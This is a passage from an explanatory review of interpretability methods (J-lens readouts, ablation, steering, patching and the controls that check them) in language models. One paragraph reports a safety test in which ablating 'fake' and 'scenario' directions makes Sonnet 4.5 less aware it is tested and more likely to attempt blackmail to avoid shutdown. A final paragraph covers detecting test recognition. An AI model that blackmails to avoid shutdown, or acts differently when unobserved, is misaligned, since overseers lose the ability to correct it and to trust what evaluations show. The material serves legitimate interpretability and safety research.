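The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α, so a mixture with 60 per cent of country A gave a share of roughly 0.6. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the state stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, states in the middle and late layers were mostly close to one of the two countries, and which one could depend on the sentence.

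The J-lens readout changed at a similar depth. When the embedding was purely one country's, that country's name appeared in the readout after a few layers, but when it was an even mixture of two, neither name appeared until about 38 per cent depth. This is good evidence that something in the model changes there, at least for country names. It is weaker evidence about ordinary ambiguity, such as whether "Jordan" means a person or a country, because no real text produces half of one embedding and half of another. A series of nonlinear layers might also sharpen such a mixture without any special boundary between bands.

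### Empty or unreadable

The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the first third of the network lacks content that the model could put into words or the J-lens can't read it. The last row of the table gives a reason to suspect the lens. If the vectors for all words lie in a small part of the space, the lens can hardly distinguish between words, whatever the state contains.

Other methods do find content in the early states. Llama 2 could repeat whole words from states at layers 5 to 7 of 32, about a fifth of the way through. Busigin and Pinter found a direction at the third layer of the same model that predicted with an AUC of 0.94 whether the pieces of a word would join successfully. The early states in the mixing experiment also closely tracked the proportions of the two countries, so they must have contained some information about the countries.

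How early the J-lens works also depends on the word. In Gemma, it ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1, and "Texas" showed up at "Dallas" about a fifth of the way through the layers. But on prompts for antonyms or French translations, it ranked the word to be converted only about 200th at that word's own token at layer 4. At "comfortable", it showed formatting tokens up to layer 12, and the word entered the top five only at layer 23. The word was in the state all along, since copying the whole state from a prompt with another word changed the answer to fit that other word in 80 to 88 per cent of cases at the best layer.

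Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging behind the J-lens. A country's name has similar effects in most texts, but "flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary database WordNet, and their different effects partly cancel in the average. Words with more senses ranked lower at layer 4, with correlations of 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words. The context seems to settle the sense around layer 16, and the word is easier to read with the lens after that.

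The early layers therefore contain the identity of words and some facts about them, partly in formats that the J-lens can't read. It is less clear whether they also contain the more abstract content found in the middle band, such as an assessment of the text as a whole, because none of these experiments tested for it there.

### Facts stored somewhere else

When a text says something about a person after naming them, only tokens after the name can carry that information, and these tokens can carry information about more than one person.

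When a text describes several people in turn, the state at one token contains information about both the person the text is describing now and the one before. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, trained probes to separate the two. The model they tested stores them in "slots", sets of directions that are largely perpendicular to each other.

Suppose a text describes Alice as tall and then Bob as short. Suppose also that the state has two coordinates, the first for the current person's height and the second for the previous person's, with 1 for tall and −1 for short. After Bob's description, the state is (−1, 1). A probe that reads the first coordinate gives Bob's height but not Alice's. A probe that reads the second returns "tall", and a researcher who didn't know that this coordinate describes the previous person would mistake this for Bob's height.

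The model uses both slots to work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring people have conflicting traits. But for a direct question such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", it uses only the current person's slot, even though a linear probe can also find the answer in the other slot.

Conclusions about a whole passage may be stored at punctuation. Another prompt from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives Claude a series of past choices between A and B, followed by a statement that the latest result made it happy or sad. Claude then has to decide whether to repeat its last choice. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the J-lens lists "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The decision depends on the word "happy" or "sad", so no earlier state can contain it, and a search for it has to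 include later tokens, including the full stop.

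## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A readout can show that a state contains information, but not that the model relies on it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as ablation, steering or patching, and a positive result means something different for each.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Let v be a direction of length one. Ablation removes the component of the state along v:

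h' = h − (v · h)v

Suppose the state at "Jordan" is (2, 1) and "basketball" lies along (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. If the model no longer answers "basketball", its answer on this prompt depended on this component. That conclusion holds only if removing an equally large component along an unrelated direction disrupts the answer less.

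Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

If the output changes as expected, later layers can respond to v. This doesn't show that they do so on ordinary text, where the state may never extend as far along v. States are also longer in larger models, so the same strength α changes them proportionally less. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets α to a fixed fraction of the state's length.

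Patching copies a state from another run. If copying the state at "Woods" from a prompt about Tiger Woods makes the model answer "golf", that state contains whatever distinguishes the two athletes' sports, but the result doesn't show along which direction. To test one direction, researchers copy only the component along it:

h' = h + (v · h_other − v · h)v

Success supports a more specific claim, that the difference lies along v, but this kind of patch can also succeed for the wrong reason.

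### Swapping one concept for another

The Anthropic researchers who wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a variant that needs no second run. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts within one state. With the J-lens vectors of the two words as the columns of a matrix V, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coefficients c that bring the weighted sum of the two vectors closest to h, and σ swaps the two coefficients. The part of h outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

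For example, let "spider" be (1, 0, 0), "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state (3.6, 0.8, 5). The state contains 3 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). After the swap it contains 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.8, 2.4, 5).

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item that wasn't among its ten likeliest answers. When they used J-lens directions to make the swap, the new item reached the top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. This is expected because a J-lens vector is by construction a direction that makes the model more likely to say a particular word.

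A better test starts from vectors made without the lens. For each concept, the researchers recorded the state just before the model responded to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part (the closest sum of 16 J-lens vectors) and the rest. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping along it put the target in the top five in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping along the rest did so in 5 per cent. That 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every layer and position, so it also depended on the J-space.

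The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the scaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The experiment shows that the J-space part has a much stronger effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

### Changing a step in the reasoning

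Swaps are more informative when the swapped word isn't the answer. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the Anthropic researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the output changed to "6". Over 50 such two-step prompts, with random targets from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often.

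They also repeated the test of the two parts on 90 two-step prompts, using vectors for the unspoken middle step. The J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and the rest of the vector changed it in 28 per cent. When they held the J-space coordinates fixed, the second figure fell to 6 per cent.

Neel Nanda considered a simpler explanation for such results, though he thought it unlikely. A model asked for the capital of the country that champagne comes from might reach "Paris" without using "France" as an intermediate step. The two words could share a direction for French things, and the model could work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them to get "Paris". Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer directly by altering the shared direction.

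If that explanation were right, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work at the same layers. But in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the country before it has computed the capital. The explanation may still hold for some prompts in other models, since Nanda found some prompts in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B where the two swaps were about equally effective.

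Arithmetic gives stronger evidence. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to work out 21 and then 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model became much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, the swap can't simply have made the model output a word associated with 63. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space.

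### Ablation across fourteen tasks

To find out which tasks need the J-space, the researchers removed its main contents. At every position, over a band of layers, they removed the state's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left intact the components for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its next word.

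Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on five of the fourteen tasks as it did without ablation, even when the ablation covered the widest band of layers. These were multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It did much worse than the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 on seven others: deciphering a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step reasoning, translation and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same maths problems. Under ablation, the model did much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps partly substituted for the J-space.

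The Anthropic researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and isn't needed for more automatic processing. However, the unaffected tasks mostly ask for a label, a choice or words copied from a passage, while several of the impaired ones require the model to write longer text of its own. Sparing only the most likely next tokens doesn't protect words the model would have produced a little later, so part of the damage may come from making those words harder to produce.

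### Changing the words without changing the reasoning

This problem affects any intervention that uses directions tied to words. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that discovers a plan to shut it down and material it could use for blackmail. The researchers removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. The model may have stopped representing the situation as a test, or it may have been unable to write "this is fake" in its reasoning, with the rest of the text following from that omission.

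Another of their experiments separates the two possibilities better. It used 63 prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model was told to name either the country hinted at or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in earlier layers had little effect when the model was supposed to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change to another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The early ablation can't have worked by suppressing the word, since it made the word more likely. The model apparently needed the early representation to avoid the right country.

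Changing the answer format is another useful check. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with random ones of the same length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 in the original answer format and 5.49 for direct answers, but zero with reversed answers. A direction that changed only the underlying concept should have worked in every format.

An intervention can also damage the model's responses in general. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, found that erasing a direction made the response worse on 3 of 25 prompts. It concluded that the J-lens is more useful for reading states than for changing them.

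### States that no text produces

Suppose two features always occur together, so that real states lie near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Patching only the first coordinate can produce (−1, 1), which no text produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never otherwise would. Steering with a large α carries the same risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural states, and noted that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Unnatural states can be harmless, but they can also activate pathways that play no part in normal processing and still produce the output the researcher expected.

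Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, since it varies with the input but no later computation uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

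Copying the third unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives an output of 5, even though this direction ignores the third unit. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), with an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and writes half of it into the dormant second unit. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores x along this direction, which it never uses.

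### The illusion in GPT-2 and the reply

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives some milk to someone the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by using the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers looked for one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, each meant to make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model switched to the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent would leave the model with no preference on average.

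| What the patch copied | MLP: preference removed | MLP: switched | Stream: preference removed | Stream: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the direction had a clear effect even though copying the whole layer's activations did not weaken the preference. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768 and so ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

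The residual stream is less prone to this problem. Everything earlier layers have written at a position passes through the stream there, so no copy of the signal can bypass a patch at that position. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that left every later component unaffected. They defined "connected" for the stream using three attention heads known to copy the right name.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". Real states vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine feature direction will often have a disconnected part too. The paper argues that the test rejects even the third unit of the small network. The connected part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

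The connected part from that calculation is shorter than length one, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then also passes the test, because its connected part lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), so we can't use the small network to tell whether the test works.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider removing nearly half the preference a large effect for one component, since several such components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, which found each direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Neither group thinks this MLP layer represents the order of the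 names, so the practical advice is to copy the whole component as well and to test the direction on new examples.

How often such interventions mislead in practice is still disputed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies a real model by adding pathways that have no effect on benchmark prompts. Researchers can then tell which interventions are misleading and test methods for detecting them.

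### When an intervention fails

A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Anthropic researchers tried 192 swaps in prompts about facts related to countries, months, animals and number words, such as a country's capital or language. Only 76 swaps produced the answer that matched the new word, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly active. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the number words' J-lens vectors.

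The model may also have a second copy of the information. If later layers respond when either of two components contains "basketball", removing one changes nothing, and researchers have to remove both to see that the model needs the information. Other components can also compensate after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how to find the backups by removing the main components first and then measuring which others have become more important.

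Suppressing a feature may also have no effect because the model uses it only for other questions. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two features in a Claude model that both responded to "green" and raised the scores of green-related words. When the model was asked to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature mostly connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed its answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

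They then tested whether these downstream connections could predict which features would steer the model. In each of ten groups of three to five similar features, only one changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the score was the position of the right one, from 0 for first to 1 for last. Guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that activated each feature most, the score was 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promoted lowered it to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, it was 0.355. Downstream connections helped, but these results are preliminary and the predictions were still often wrong.

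### Controls for a sound reading

The most basic control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of equal size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls: directions extracted in the same way from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions do. The steering directions had an average effect of 0.124, compared with nearly zero for all three controls. Another check is to steer towards a competing concept. If one direction favours "Paris" over "Tokyo", the direction for "Tokyo" should make the model favour "Tokyo" over "Paris".

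Random directions drawn evenly from the whole space can be a weak control, because later layers may hardly respond to most of them. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore also draws directions from the eight dimensions in which the states vary most. Its third control reuses the differences between paired examples, which were averaged to produce the steering direction, but gives each difference a random sign before averaging. The data and the rest of the procedure stay the same, but some of the original direction can remain. With 100 pairs, the new average typically keeps about a tenth of the component shared by all the differences.

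Running the method on an untrained model, or one with shuffled weights, shows what it finds when there is nothing to discover. Makelov and colleagues succeeded with random MLP weights, which suggests that a search for effective directions can pass its own test on an untrained or shuffled model. For a readout, researchers should also check how much the input text alone reveals, as Li and colleagues did when they gave a model the text in place of the states.

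Finally, independent methods should agree. The Anthropic researchers checked the J-lens's readings of Opus 4.5 on the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without using the lens. They averaged the states over many prompts in which an intermediate result had one value, subtracted the average for another value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing the first intermediate result, 21, affected the answer at around 71 per cent of the model's depth, and changing the second, 42, did so at around 79 per cent. The J-lens had shown the two numbers at the same depths.

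They also compared the J-lens with natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6. A simple score based on the J-lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation" predicted at which positions the autoencoder's text would suggest that the model recognised a test, with an AUC of 0.853. This agreement is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, because both methods could be responding to artificial wording in the prompt.
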